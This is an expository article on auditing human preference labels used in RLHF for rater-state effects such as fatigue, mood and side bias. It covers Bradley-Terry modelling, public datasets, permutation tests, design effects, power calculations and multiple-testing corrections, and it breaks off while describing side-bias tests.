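# Auditing human preference data for rater-state effects: statistical tests and their limits

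## Preference labels and the ways a rater's state can alter them

Developers train AI chat systems partly on human judgements. A human rater reads a prompt and two possible responses and picks one. The record of that pick is a preference label. The developer uses many such labels to train a reward model, which can score any response, and then uses those scores to train the chat system. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

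The labels may also reflect things unrelated to the responses. A rater may be tired, upset or four hours into a session, or may favour whichever response appears on the left of the screen. An audit looks for these effects before anyone trains a reward model on the data. There is little published evidence from preference data itself. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that as of 2026 no open model had come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Much of the evidence therefore comes from other labelling tasks, such as scoring a single post for harm or comparing two exam essays, and findings from one kind of task do not always apply to another.

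### From a choice to a score

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), on how chat systems should use what they remember about a user, describes a typical way of collecting preference labels. Participants saw a query with Response A and Response B side by side and chose one of five answers, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Some early RLHF work used an eight-point scale, which has no middle point for a tie. Lambert explains that developers still reduced these ratings to a binary signal before training the reward model. The "chosen" response is only the one the rater preferred of the two, and both may be wrong.

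Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, represent a preference record as four items: the prompt, the two responses, and a zero or one for the choice. The record doesn't include who the rater was, what time they chose, or which side of the screen each response was on. The researchers also note a difficulty for every audit, which is that preference data usually has no ground truth. There is no independent knowledge of which response is really better, because two careful people can legitimately prefer different ones.

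The standard route from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It ties the chance of a choice to the gap between two scores:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A and B have equal scores, the chance that a rater chooses A is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. The score gap equals the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing A to the chance of choosing B. If 73 raters in 100 choose A, the odds are 73 to 27, the logarithm of that ratio is about 1, and A's score should be about 1 higher than B's.

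In training, the reward model scores both responses in a labelled pair, and the formula converts the difference between the scores into a predicted probability of the rater's actual choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 0.31 if the chosen response leads by 1 and 1.31 if it trails by 1. The training algorithm adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Since only differences matter, adding 10 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged. The book also warns that the score reflects whatever aspects of the responses the raters were using, not quality in itself. If tired raters favour longer responses, the reward model learns to give longer responses higher scores.

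### State, trait and ordinary disagreement

Rater state means the rater's temporary condition while judging, such as fatigue, mood, attention or strain. Traits, such as first language, religion or habitual strictness, stay much the same from one session to the next. The distinction is not always clear, because a trait may affect a judgement only when something reminds the rater of it.

Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, tested whether prompting annotators to recall their own experience of a topic changes their ratings. Their 104 annotators each rated ten ambiguous social-media posts for harm on a five-point scale. Before starting, 60 of them read a short scenario and talked with a chatbot, which drew out their experience of the topic and turned it into a short first-person narrative. The other 44 did not. The mean harm rating was 3.12 with the conversation and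 2.78 without it. Recruiting people with direct experience of the topic, a trait, made no detectable difference to the ratings (p = .61), but the conversation did (p = .029, comparing one mean per participant). The sample is small, some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see, and the researchers chose posts on which background was likely to matter, so they treat the effect as an upper bound. The annotators also rated each post on its own instead of comparing posts.

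State effects also differ from ordinary disagreement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator reads as informative, another as emotionally supportive, and a third as actionable. Each may apply their own reading consistently for months, so their labels conflict even though no annotator's state has changed.

Inconsistency within one person does not prove a change of state either. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers, and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Changes in mood or attention may explain some of the disagreement, but chance in close calls is enough to produce this figure. Suppose a rater's condition never varies and, on every pair, they have an 80% chance of picking the response they tend to like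 better. Two independent judgements will both favour that response 64% of the time and the other one 4% of the time, for a total agreement of 68%.

In a state effect, the probability of each label changes with the rater's condition. Common summary statistics can miss this. *It's Up to Interpretation* reports that different emotional states produced diverging preferences that standard measures of agreement between annotators could not distinguish from random noise. Its annotators were language models, so the result shows a weakness in the statistics but provides no evidence about people.

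### One equation for the three effects

To say how a state might act, it helps to replace each response's single score with the features that a rater rewards, such as accuracy, length or warmth. The log-odds of choosing the response on the left are then

log-odds(left) = c × [w · (features of left − features of right)] + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each feature. The dot means to multiply each feature difference by its weight and add the results. The consistency factor c sets how reliably the rater follows the weighted difference, and the side term b is a bonus that the left response gets regardless of its content. When c is 1 and b is 0, the equation is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

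These parts are all familiar. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) traces the Bradley-Terry model to the ranking of sports competitors and lists an extension for home-field advantage, which serves the same purpose as b. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes a version that gives each annotator a consistency factor, with very small values meaning nearly random choices. An audit must also let c, w and b vary within each rater as that rater's condition changes.

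A rater in their usual state might give accuracy a weight of 1.5 and warmth a weight of 0.5. Response A is one point more accurate than response B but one point less warm. The weighted difference is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the rater picks A 73% of the time. Response C is one point more accurate and one point warmer than response D, so the difference is 2 and the rater picks C 88% of the time. The table gives both percentages after a change in b, c or w. The numbers are invented and only illustrate the patterns.

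| Rater's condition | A over B, A on the left | A over B, A on the right | C over D, C on the left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual state | 73% | 73% | 88% |
| Side bias (b rises from 0 to 0.4) | 80% | 65% | 92% |
| Added noise (c falls from 1 to 0.5) | 62% | 62% | 73% |
| Mild criterion shift (warmth weight rises to 1) | 62% | 62% | 92% |
| Strong criterion shift (warmth weight rises to 2) | 38% | 38% | 97% |

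Side bias is a tendency to choose the response on one side regardless of its content. In the example, it raises A's selection rate from 73% to 80% when A is on the left and lowers it to 65% when A is on the right. If A appears equally often on each side, the average is about 72%, so balanced placement removes nearly all of the distortion from the comparison between A and B, though the individual labels remain less informative.

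Added noise makes choices more random without favouring any kind of response. A falls to 62% and C to 73%, closer to an even split, but both still lead. Noise can also expose an existing side bias. As c approaches zero, the choice comes to depend only on b and not on the content. If b is 0.4, the rater then picks the left response 60% of the time on every pair.

Researchers model label noise in more than one way. Liu and colleagues, who mention exhaustion as one cause of poor labels, assume that an annotator either judges a pair carefully or flips a coin. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes one model that reverses some labels and another that scales the score difference. Flipping a coin on a fifth of the pairs has the same effect as reversing a tenth of the labels, so the coin-flip and reversal models are equivalent. Scaling has a different effect, and the difference shows on obvious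 pairs. A rater who guesses on one pair in five will choose the favoured response at most 90% of the time, however obvious the choice. A rater whose consistency factor, c, has halved will still choose it 98% of the time on a pair whose log-odds were 8 before the halving. Lapses of attention look more like coin flips, and a general decline in the ability to tell responses apart looks more like a smaller c, but that is a guess about psychology that the algebra cannot settle.

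A criterion shift changes which properties of a response the rater rewards. When the weight on warmth rises from 0.5 to 2, the weighted difference between A and B becomes 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so A wins 38% of the time and the preference reverses. Swapping the sides does not correct this. Neither does collecting more labels from raters in the same condition, which only gives a more precise estimate of the altered weights.

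The mild version is harder to audit because it gives 62% on A against B, the same as added noise, so repeating that pair cannot tell them apart. The second pair can, because noise lowers C's share to 73%, whereas the extra weight on warmth raises it to 92%. An audit therefore needs some pairs in which the suspect feature favors the same response as the other things raters value, and some in which it favors the opposite response. The data also cannot determine c and w separately, because doubling c has the same effect as doubling every weight. "Noise" and "criterion shift" have meaning only relative to a reference state. Noise is a proportional decrease in all the weights from that state, and a criterion shift is a change in their proportions.

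This distinction affects how labels can be repaired. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) vary the consistency factor c between comparisons, whereas most RLHF work holds it fixed. A language model estimates how likely each choice is to reflect a cognitive bias, and suspect choices get a smaller c and so less influence on the reward model. This can limit the damage from a directional error if the language model detects it. But a smaller c represents a less consistent rater, not one who has started to reward something else, which would be a change in w. Horter, Markham and colleagues also constructed their preference labels from question sets designed to elicit known biases, by default marking the biased answer as preferred three times in four, so the work does not measure anyone's state.

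### Why a change of leniency cancels

Mood most obviously affects generosity. A cheerful marker gives higher marks. In a pairwise choice this kind of effect vanishes. Suppose that a good mood adds the same amount m to the rater's opinion of both responses:

(score of left + m) − (score of right + m) = score of left − score of right

The gap is what it was, and so is the chance of choosing either response.

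Psychologists studied this problem long before anyone trained a reward model. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, a chapter on comparing exam scripts from different boards, recounts how Louis Thurstone, who founded the theory of such judgements in the 1920s, worried about "generous" and "mean" moods that raise or lower a judge's impression of both objects together. Thurstone hoped that an opposite tendency, to exaggerate the difference between two things seen side by side, would offset the effect. In 1978 David Andrich showed that this offset is unnecessary, because a term for the judge's overall severity drops out of the comparison. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, relied on the same cancellation when 23 teachers and examiners compared 564 geography essays. They attach the condition that judges share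 the criteria by which they perceive differences in quality, and a criterion shift violates that condition.

A change in how a rater scores single items may not change which of two items they choose, so evidence from rating tasks does not apply directly to preference labels. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), annotators marked items from research papers as annoying or not. One annotator marked 5.6% of the 2026 items as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day. The rate stayed flat within each batch. If that annotator had grown equally less patient with everything, they would still have given the same answers on both days when asked which of two items was more annoying. Raj, in *PEBS*, similarly treats raters of AI responses as having different offsets and slopes on the rating scale. An offset cancels when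 one rater compares two responses. A slope changes the size of the gap between the scores but not which response scores higher, so it need not affect the choice either.

The same question applies to larger effects. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing highly inconsistent annotators from rating data moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale and reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Some of that movement may be a difference in severity, which a comparison would have removed, but the averages can't be used to tell how much. The harm ratings of Munir and colleagues provide slightly more evidence. If the conversation had added 0.34 to every post's rating, pairwise choices between posts would not have changed. But the increase was uneven (25 of the 30 posts scored higher), and in their written reasons the annotators relied less on the literal text and more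 on their own experience. This looks like a change of criteria, though only a comparison task could confirm it.

A rater's leniency cancels only when a single judgement covers both responses, so cancellation also depends on how the dataset's pairs were made. Lambert describes a simple method in which raters score responses one at a time and the developer then pairs the highest-scoring response with a lower one. A rater in a generous mood might give one response a 4, then give an equally good one a 3 later that day in a bad mood. If the developer paired the two, the dataset would record a preference that the rater never had.

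### The rater-state hypothesis of 2026

A 2026 paper gives the most developed account of how a rater's condition might reach an AI system through preference labels. It starts from the working conditions of people who label data for AI companies, which include high volumes, low pay, precarious contracts and repeated exposure to disturbing material. The hypothesis is that raters under sustained strain may come to favour responses that acknowledge feelings at once, validate the user unconditionally, mirror the user's emotion and dwell on it at length before turning to practical help. In the equation's terms, this is a criterion shift towards warmth, concentrated on prompts about distress, loneliness or loss. The strain might carry over from earlier safety work, such as labelling violent content, or arise during preference work itself when the prompts concern abuse or self-harm.

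The argument rests on three definitions. A *rater state shift* is a change in the rater's chance of preferring one response to another, which may be large for some kinds of prompt and near zero for others. The *rater state confound* is the resulting distortion of the records, in which labels reflect the rater's condition as well as their judgement of the responses. *Correlated rater state bias* arises when raters who share an employer, a schedule or exposure to disturbing material shift in the same direction, so pooling their labels may not cancel the error. The paper also calculates how such a shift would affect the reward model, and predicts that raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with accumulated exposure, a prediction that only private company records could test.

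This is a hypothesis with a plan for auditing it. The paper contains no measurements of preference raters. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and public sources rarely show whether the people who did this work also compared responses for RLHF. Nobody has yet measured the size of the proposed shift, and the values in the calculation are illustrative.

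The hypothesis's pilot study does not fill this gap, because it examines what AI models write, not the labels. The plan is to give 200 prompts, a quarter of them neutral requests for information, to three successive training stages of one openly available model, Tülu 3 8B, and to count features such as validating phrases and how early they appear in a response. This would test whether the features can be measured reliably and whether they differ between kinds of prompt and stages of training. Even a clear difference would not be evidence that raters' moods had an effect, because another AI model, GPT-4o, not people, rated the new comparisons used in the preference-tuning stage.

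## Records, random assignment and valid error rates

An audit of the labels themselves depends on what the developer kept. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, note that the only fields common to all datasets of pairwise human preferences are the prompt, the two responses and the choice. An auditor who has only these fields cannot sort the labels by person, hour or screen layout.

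An auditor with good records can still reach the wrong answer. Late labels in a session may differ from early ones because the later pairs were harder, not because the raters were tired. Also, 10,000 labels from 50 people provide far less evidence than 10,000 independent labels would.

### What to record about each label

| Field | What an auditor can do with it |
| --- | --- |
| Rater ID | Compare a rater with themselves, and count how many people produced the labels |
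| Session ID | Separate changes within one sitting from changes between days |
| Timestamp | Look for drift over hours or weeks, and find breaks and rushed answers |
| Position in session | Compare the fiftieth choice with the first, and find out which item came just before |
| Place on screen | Test for side bias |
| Response source (the model that wrote it) | Check that a stronger model did not appear more often on one side or late in the project |
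| Guideline version | Separate a change in the raters from a change in their instructions |

An auditor can reconstruct some of these records from others. With rater IDs and timestamps, the auditor can split each rater's labels into sessions at every gap of, say, 30 minutes, then number the labels within each session. The auditor cannot reconstruct position on screen afterwards.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), the source of the strain hypothesis described above, reports that timestamps are often available and rater IDs less reliably so. Records of breaks, workload and earlier assignments are usually missing. The paper suggests substitutes, such as the share of distressing prompts among a rater's recent items. This share measures what the rater saw, which may or may not have changed their condition.

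### What the public datasets contain

Eight public datasets of preferences between AI responses illustrate how uneven the records are. The datasets differ in how the preferences were collected.

The best-known preference dataset is HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) counts 169,352 comparisons from 115 raters in it and classes it as not disaggregated, meaning that users cannot link labels to individual raters. The same paper introduces Community Alignment, which separates labels by rater. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries, who each chose the best of four responses. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, so an auditor can compare raters on the same prompts.

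Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. LMSYS (2023), the group that started the site, released 33,000 of these conversations with an anonymised user ID and a timestamp, so an auditor can follow one person across several days. The site later became LMArena, whose *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* announces a release of 140,000 conversations from 2025. The key fields it lists include a session ID and each vote's position in the session, but no user ID or timestamp. An auditor can therefore see the order of votes within a session but cannot tell whether two sessions belong to the same person. Even within a session, LMArena only assumes that all the votes come from one user.

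In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk and colleagues document their data unusually thoroughly. For each of the 8,011 conversations from 1,396 participants, they list a participant ID, a conversation ID, the name of the model behind each response, the time the conversation ended and how long it took. The times are less precise than they look because some participants finished a conversation over several sittings, and the longest recorded duration is nearly five hours. The file also numbers the responses within each turn, but at random, so the numbers don't show where a response appeared on the screen. An auditor who mistook them for screen order would find no side bias even if the raters had one. Participants scored each response on a slider instead of picking a winner. Since they scored competing responses in the same turn, converting the scores into preferences should mostly cancel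 any general change in leniency.

Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets keep the labels "Response 1" and "Response 2" and contain three to five judgements of each pair. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes the first set of preferences, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger set from more than 6,400 raters. *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses response times to estimate how strong a preference is, draws on the MultiPref dataset. MultiPref contains four labels per pair from a pool of 227 raters, along with rater identities and the time spent on each judgement.

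| Dataset | Rater ID | Session or conversation ID | Time | Place on screen | Response source | Raters per item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | No | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| Chatbot Arena 33K | Yes | – | Timestamp | – | Yes | – |
| PRISM | Yes | Yes | End and length of conversation | No | Yes | 1 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | – | – | – | Response 1 or 2 | – | 3–5 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | – | – | – | Response 1 or 2 | – | 3–5 |
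| MultiPref | Yes | – | Time spent | – | – | 4 |
| Community Alignment | Yes | – | – | – | – | 10 or more on 2,582 prompts |
| LMArena 140K | – | Yes, with vote order | – | Model A or B | Yes | Almost always 1 |

A dash means the descriptions cited here do not establish whether the release has the field, so an auditor should check the files. The last entry for LMArena follows from *Arena 140K*, Stanford AIMS Lab's summary page for the dataset, which reports that prompts almost never recur across pairs of models.

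It also matters whether a release contains the raw labels. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues filtered the labels in HelpSteer2-Preference, which are on a scale from −3 to 3. For each pair of responses, they kept the three judgements that agreed best, and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. If four raters gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair is dropped. This filtering raised a standard measure of agreement, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, from 0.489 to 0.843.

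That filter is a sensible way to remove mistakes before training, but it causes a problem for an audit. If one rater in five is exhausted or upset, that rater's label is more likely than the others to disagree with the rest, and the filter will tend to delete it. A shift shared by most of the raters on a pair will remain in the data. An auditor who sees only the filtered labels will therefore underestimate individual lapses but may still find shared ones.

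### Why assignment matters more than the choice of test

Suppose raters choose the longer response 50% of the time in their first hour and 53% in their third. Whether this difference is evidence that the raters changed depends on assignment, the process that determines which rater sees which pair, when, and in what order.

Under **random assignment**, the platform picks each rater's next pair at random. The third-hour pairs then differ from the first-hour pairs only by chance, so if the ratings differ by more than chance would explain, an auditor can attribute the difference to being later in the session. The auditor cannot tell whether fatigue, boredom, practice or meal breaks caused it, because the platform did not assign any of those separately.

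Raters can also undo the randomisation by skipping tasks. In HelpSteer2-Preference, they could skip any they felt unable to judge. If tired raters skip more of the long and difficult pairs, the late labels will come from an easier set even though the platform assigned the pairs at random. A useful log therefore includes the pairs that raters skipped.

Under **fixed assignment**, a rule determines which pairs each rater sees and in what order. The simplest rule gives everyone the same list in the same order. Pair 300 then always comes late, and no analysis can separate the effect of its content from the effect of its position. An easy partial fix is to start half of the raters in the middle of the list, so that each pair appears early for some raters and late for others.

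*HelpSteer3-Preference* assigned prompts to vendors by a fixed rule. Scale AI supplied the raters for general, science and code prompts, and Translated supplied them for prompts in languages other than English. Ratings from Scale's raters mostly cluster around a clear preference for one response, while those from Translated's raters cluster around a tie. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale may have trained its raters to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the responses differed less.

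The data give mixed evidence for the vendor explanation. The code prompts came from the same collection of user conversations as the multilingual prompts, yet the code labels have Scale's two-peaked pattern, which favours the explanation. But Scale's raters also labelled HelpSteer2-Preference, and those labels cluster around a tie, which counts against it, though the guidelines had changed between the two projects. Collecting more labels in the same way would not settle the question, because neither vendor judged a random share of the other's prompts.

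Under **adaptive assignment**, a rater's earlier answers affect what they are shown next. This is common in chat data, where a preferred response becomes part of the conversation. In PRISM, participants first scored up to four responses from different models. *PRISM-X* (2026) explains that the platform then kept the highest-rated model for the rest of the conversation and showed two further responses from it at each turn. Later comparisons are therefore between two answers from the same model, which will often be more alike than answers from different models. Scores would probably move closer together after the first turn even if the participant did not tire. An auditor who did not know the design might mistake this for fatigue.

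LMArena draws a new pair of models at random after each vote, but gives both models the winning response as context, so the context depends on the user's earlier choices. An auditor can still compare models fairly within a given context, but comparing first votes with tenth votes confounds the user's state with the length of the conversation and those earlier choices. LMArena found that several models' win rates depend on vote order, for reasons that may be unrelated to the user's state.

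One remedy is to use only first votes, which make up about 70% of the LMArena data, or only opening turns, since neither depends on earlier choices in the same conversation. But LMArena users and PRISM participants wrote their own prompts on topics the platform didn't assign, so someone may ask easy questions on arrival and hard ones an hour later.

Statistical controls for prompt topic and response length help account for differences that an auditor has thought of and measured. Random assignment also balances unmeasured differences, on average. A simple comparison of percentages from a small randomised dataset can therefore be better evidence than an elaborate model of a large adaptive dataset.

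### The permutation test, step by step

A permutation test compares the observed result with the results of shuffling the data in ways that would make no systematic difference if there were no effect. It does not require the labels to follow a particular distribution. For example, if a platform gave each rater pairs in random order, an auditor could use the test to check whether raters choose the longer response more often in the second half of a session.

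1. Code each label as 1 if the rater chose the longer response and 0 if not, and mark it as early or late.
2. For each rater, subtract the early share of 1s from the late share. The average of these differences over all raters is the observed statistic.
3. Shuffle the early and late marks among each rater's own labels, keeping the number of each mark the same. No mark moves from one rater to another. If a rater worked several sessions, shuffle within each session.
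4. Calculate the statistic again from the shuffled marks.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are 9,999 shuffled results.
6. Count how many of them are at least as far from zero as the observed statistic. Add 1 to the count and divide by 10,000. The result is the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if position had no effect.

The added 1 stands for the real arrangement, which is itself one of the possible ones.

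A very small case shows why this works. A rater's three early labels are 0, 0 and 1, and the three late labels are all 1. The late share exceeds the early share by two thirds. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six labels count as late, and in 4 of them the late labels are all 1s. Chance alone would thus produce a rise this large 20% of the time. If a second rater has the same pattern, the chance that both would show it is 20% of 20%, or 4%. With a third rater it is 0.8%. (These figures count only rises. A test that also counts equally large falls would double them.)

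Shuffling within each rater is essential because raters differ in both their tastes and their working hours. Suppose one rater chooses the longer response 70% of the time, both early and late, and has 50 early and 150 late labels. Another chooses it 40% of the time, both early and late, and has 150 early and 50 late labels. Their pooled labels favour the longer response 47.5% of the time early and 62.5% late. Shuffling marks across both raters would make this 15-point gap look like strong evidence of drift, even though the difference between early and late labels within each rater is zero.

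Shuffling is valid only if each shuffled version of the data would have been as likely as the real one had there been no effect. A randomly ordered queue meets this condition. If the platform randomised the order only within blocks of ten pairs, the auditor must also shuffle only within those blocks. If everyone saw the same fixed list, shuffling produces sessions that the platform would never have run. The same is true of adaptive data, where a later comparison may exist only because of an earlier choice.

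A rater's mood may vary over the afternoon, making neighbouring labels similar without any general tendency to change between early and late. Shuffling single labels breaks up these runs, so the shuffled results vary too little and the test rejects too often. These rejections correctly indicate that the labels depend on when the rater gave them, but they are not valid evidence of a general late-session drift.

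To test for a general drift, the auditor can treat each session as one unit and decide by coin toss whether to swap its whole early half with its whole late half. This requires only that the two halves would be interchangeable if there were no trend. However, the number of sessions limits the strength of the evidence, no matter how many labels each session contains. Five sessions allow 32 patterns of swaps, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 in 32, or 6.3%. With six sessions it is 3.1%.

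### Labels that come in clusters

A rater's wandering mood is one example of a general problem, which is that labels are not independent. Labels from the same rater resemble each other, as do labels on the same pair and perhaps labels from the same vendor. The within-cluster correlation measures this resemblance as the share of the total variation in labels that lies between clusters. It ranges from 0, when knowing a label's cluster doesn't help predict the label, to 1, when all the labels in a cluster are identical.

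Even with a correlation of 0.1, raters can differ substantially. If they choose the longer response half of the time on average, their personal rates have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, so it is common for one rater to have a rate of 34% and another 66%.

The design effect is the factor by which this correlation inflates the variance of an estimate. For clusters of n labels each,

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × within-cluster correlation

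With 200 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.1 between labels from the same rater, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9. The 200 labels therefore carry as much information as 200 / 20.9, or about 9.6, independent labels. Another 200 from the same rater would raise this only to 9.8, and no number of labels would raise it above 10, so a developer needs more raters to learn about raters in general.

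Clustering by rater reduces the effective size of the public datasets. HH-RLHF has 169,352 comparisons, an average of about 1,470 per rater. With a correlation of 0.1, its design effect is 148, so its comparisons carry as much information about the average rater as 1,100 independent ones. PRISM has 27,172 comparisons but only about 19 per participant, so at the same correlation they are equivalent to about 9,500 independent ones. Both estimates assume that everyone contributed equally, and the true values are lower if a few people contributed most of the comparisons.

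Several judgements of the same pair also carry overlapping information. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report agreement of 0.489 for their raw labels, which is approximately the within-pair correlation on their six-step preference scale, which has no tie option. At that correlation, three labels on one pair have a design effect of 1 + 2 × 0.489 = 1.98 and carry about as much information as 1.5 independent labels. After all the filtering, which included removing pairs with an average near zero, agreement was 0.878 and three labels were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. The higher agreement is partly due to the filtering, which selected labels that agreed.

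Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk imagine five vendors, each employing 200 raters under the same working conditions, with each rater giving one label. If the correlation within vendors is 0.1, the 1,000 labels give only as much precision as about 48 independent labels. They stress that nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters, so 0.1 is an illustration here as well. They also point out that correlation does not change the average size of a shared shift in the labels, only how precisely it can be estimated.

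Analysts have two standard ways to allow for clusters when a permutation test is inconvenient, for instance because they also need to control for prompt topic. One is a mixed-effects model, which gives every rater and every pair a term of its own:

log-odds(longer response) = a + d × late + rater term + pair term

Here "late" is 1 for late labels and 0 for early ones, and d is the shift the auditor wants to estimate. The model assumes that the rater terms follow a normal distribution and estimates its width from the data. It treats the pair terms the same way. This pulls the estimate for a rater with few labels toward the average. The auditor should also let d vary by rater. Otherwise the model assumes that all raters shift equally, and a large change in a few prolific raters can look like a precisely measured change in all of them.

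The other way is to fit an ordinary regression and calculate cluster-robust standard errors. The estimate of d stays the same, but its margin of error depends on how far whole clusters, rather than single labels, depart from the model's predictions. This avoids the bell-curve assumption, and some versions handle raters and pairs together. But with fewer than about 40 clusters, the standard version tends to give margins that are too narrow.

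*HelpSteer3-Preference* has thousands of raters but only two vendors, so it provides only two observations for estimating how much vendors differ in general, and neither method can change that. Nor does either method correct a faulty assignment. Both give a valid margin of error for whatever the comparison measures, even if that includes a difference in the difficulty of the pairs.

### How many labels a test needs

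In an illustrative case from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, strained raters produce a fifth of the labels, and strain raises their chance of choosing a certain kind of response by 15 percentage points. The overall rate then rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. This effect is small for any single label, but it may matter in training if it recurs across thousands of similar pairs.

The power of a test is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. A common target is 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. To detect a difference between 50% in one group of labels and 53% in another, the standard approximation is

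labels per group = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.53 × 0.47) / 0.03² ≈ 4,400

The value 1.960 sets the false-alarm rate and 0.842 sets the power. The middle bracket adds the variances of a single label in each group. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many labels.

The figure of 4,400 labels per group assumes that labels are independent. If the two groups consist of different people, such as a day shift and a night shift, and each person gives 200 labels with a correlation of 0.1, the auditor must multiply that figure by the design effect, which gives about 91,000 labels per group, from 455 raters in each. With 4,400 labels per group, the audit would have 22 raters in each and a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way. A result of "no significant difference" would then be compatible with a shift three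 times the size of the one the auditor was looking for.

Most of these extra labels become unnecessary if each rater labels in both conditions. A rater who chooses the longer response 66% of the time does so both early and late, so this habit cancels when the auditor subtracts one share from the other. With a correlation of 0.1, differences between raters account for a tenth of the variance, and the subtraction removes only that tenth. The requirement falls to about 3,900 labels per condition, which 40 raters can supply by each giving 100 early and 100 late labels.

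| Design | Raters | Labels in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two groups, one independent label per rater | 8,800 | 8,800 |
| Two groups of different raters, 200 labels each | 910 | 182,000 |
| Same raters in both conditions, everyone shifts by 3 points | 40 | 8,000 |
| Same raters in both conditions, shifts vary around 3 points | 127 | 25,400 |

The last row assumes that individual shifts have a standard deviation of 10 points, so some people move in the opposite direction to the average. This is more realistic than assuming that everyone shifts by the same amount. It triples the required sample size, which is still a small fraction of the sample needed to compare different people.

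The method works only for conditions that vary within a person, such as time, position in the session, screen side or recent exposure to distressing prompts. It cannot compare vendors if each rater works for only one. It also still needs good assignment. PRISM has 27,172 comparisons, but about 70% come from later turns, where the participant's own earlier rating decided which model would answer. The remaining 8,011 opening turns are just enough for the 8,000-label design, but participants chose the topics and could have chosen different ones as they went on.

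### Many tests and false alarms

An audit usually involves several tests. Testing four features of a response (length, warmth, hedging and formatting) against two measures of time (hour of the day and position in the session) for five kinds of prompt takes 40 tests. If none of the effects exist, a 5% threshold will produce two false alarms on average. The chance of at least one false alarm is 87% if the tests are independent.

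The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 40 p-values must be below 0.00125. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real effects. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk choose it for their planned pilot study, which has few main comparisons.

Controlling the false discovery rate often suits a broad search better. It aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings below a chosen level, such as 5%. In the usual Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, an auditor running 40 tests ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/40, the second with 0.05 × 2/40, and so on. The auditor then reports the last p-value that is below its own threshold, along with all the smaller ones.

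Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0019, 0.0030, 0.0048 and 0.011, and the other 35 are above 0.05. The first five thresholds are 0.00125, 0.0025, 0.00375, 0.005 and 0.00625. The first four p-values fall below their thresholds and the fifth does not, so the auditor reports four effects. The auditor would have reported one effect with a Bonferroni correction and five with no correction.

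The procedure's guarantee holds when the tests are independent or when their results tend to rise and fall together. Audit tests often overlap, because warm responses also tend to be long. A version that is valid under any dependence divides the thresholds by a further 4.3 when there are 40 tests. In this example, it would leave no significant results. An auditor should therefore choose a version before seeing the results of either.

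The same goes for many smaller decisions. A session might end after a gap of 15 minutes or an hour, "late" might mean the second half or the last quarter, and the auditor might or might not exclude raters with fewer than 20 labels. Each choice is defensible, and together they amount to dozens of unreported tests. No correction can account for tests the auditor does not count. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore require researchers to fix the statistical models, the planned comparisons and the treatment of repeated observations before collecting pilot data.

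A public dataset already exists, and the auditor may have looked at it. The auditor can instead explore one half freely, write down the exact tests, and run them once on the other half. The split should be by rater. If it is by label, the same people appear in both halves, and one prolific rater's quirk that looked like a discovery in the first half will seem to be confirmed in the second.

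## Tests for which response was shown first or on which side

Side bias is easier to test for than most effects on preference labels, because a platform can swap two responses without changing their text. The weakest of the three tests below requires only a record of where each response appeared, while the strongest requires the same rater to judge the same pair twice. In a side-by-side layout, raters usually read the left response first, so none of the tests can separate a habit of clicking on the left from a preference for the response read first.

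### The share of choices on each side

If the platform places responses by coin toss, the better response lands on each side equally often, and raters without side bias will choose the left one half the time. The auditor counts the choices for each side, leaves out ties, and compares the share with 50%. For n independent choices,

z = (share − 0.5) / (0.5 / √n)

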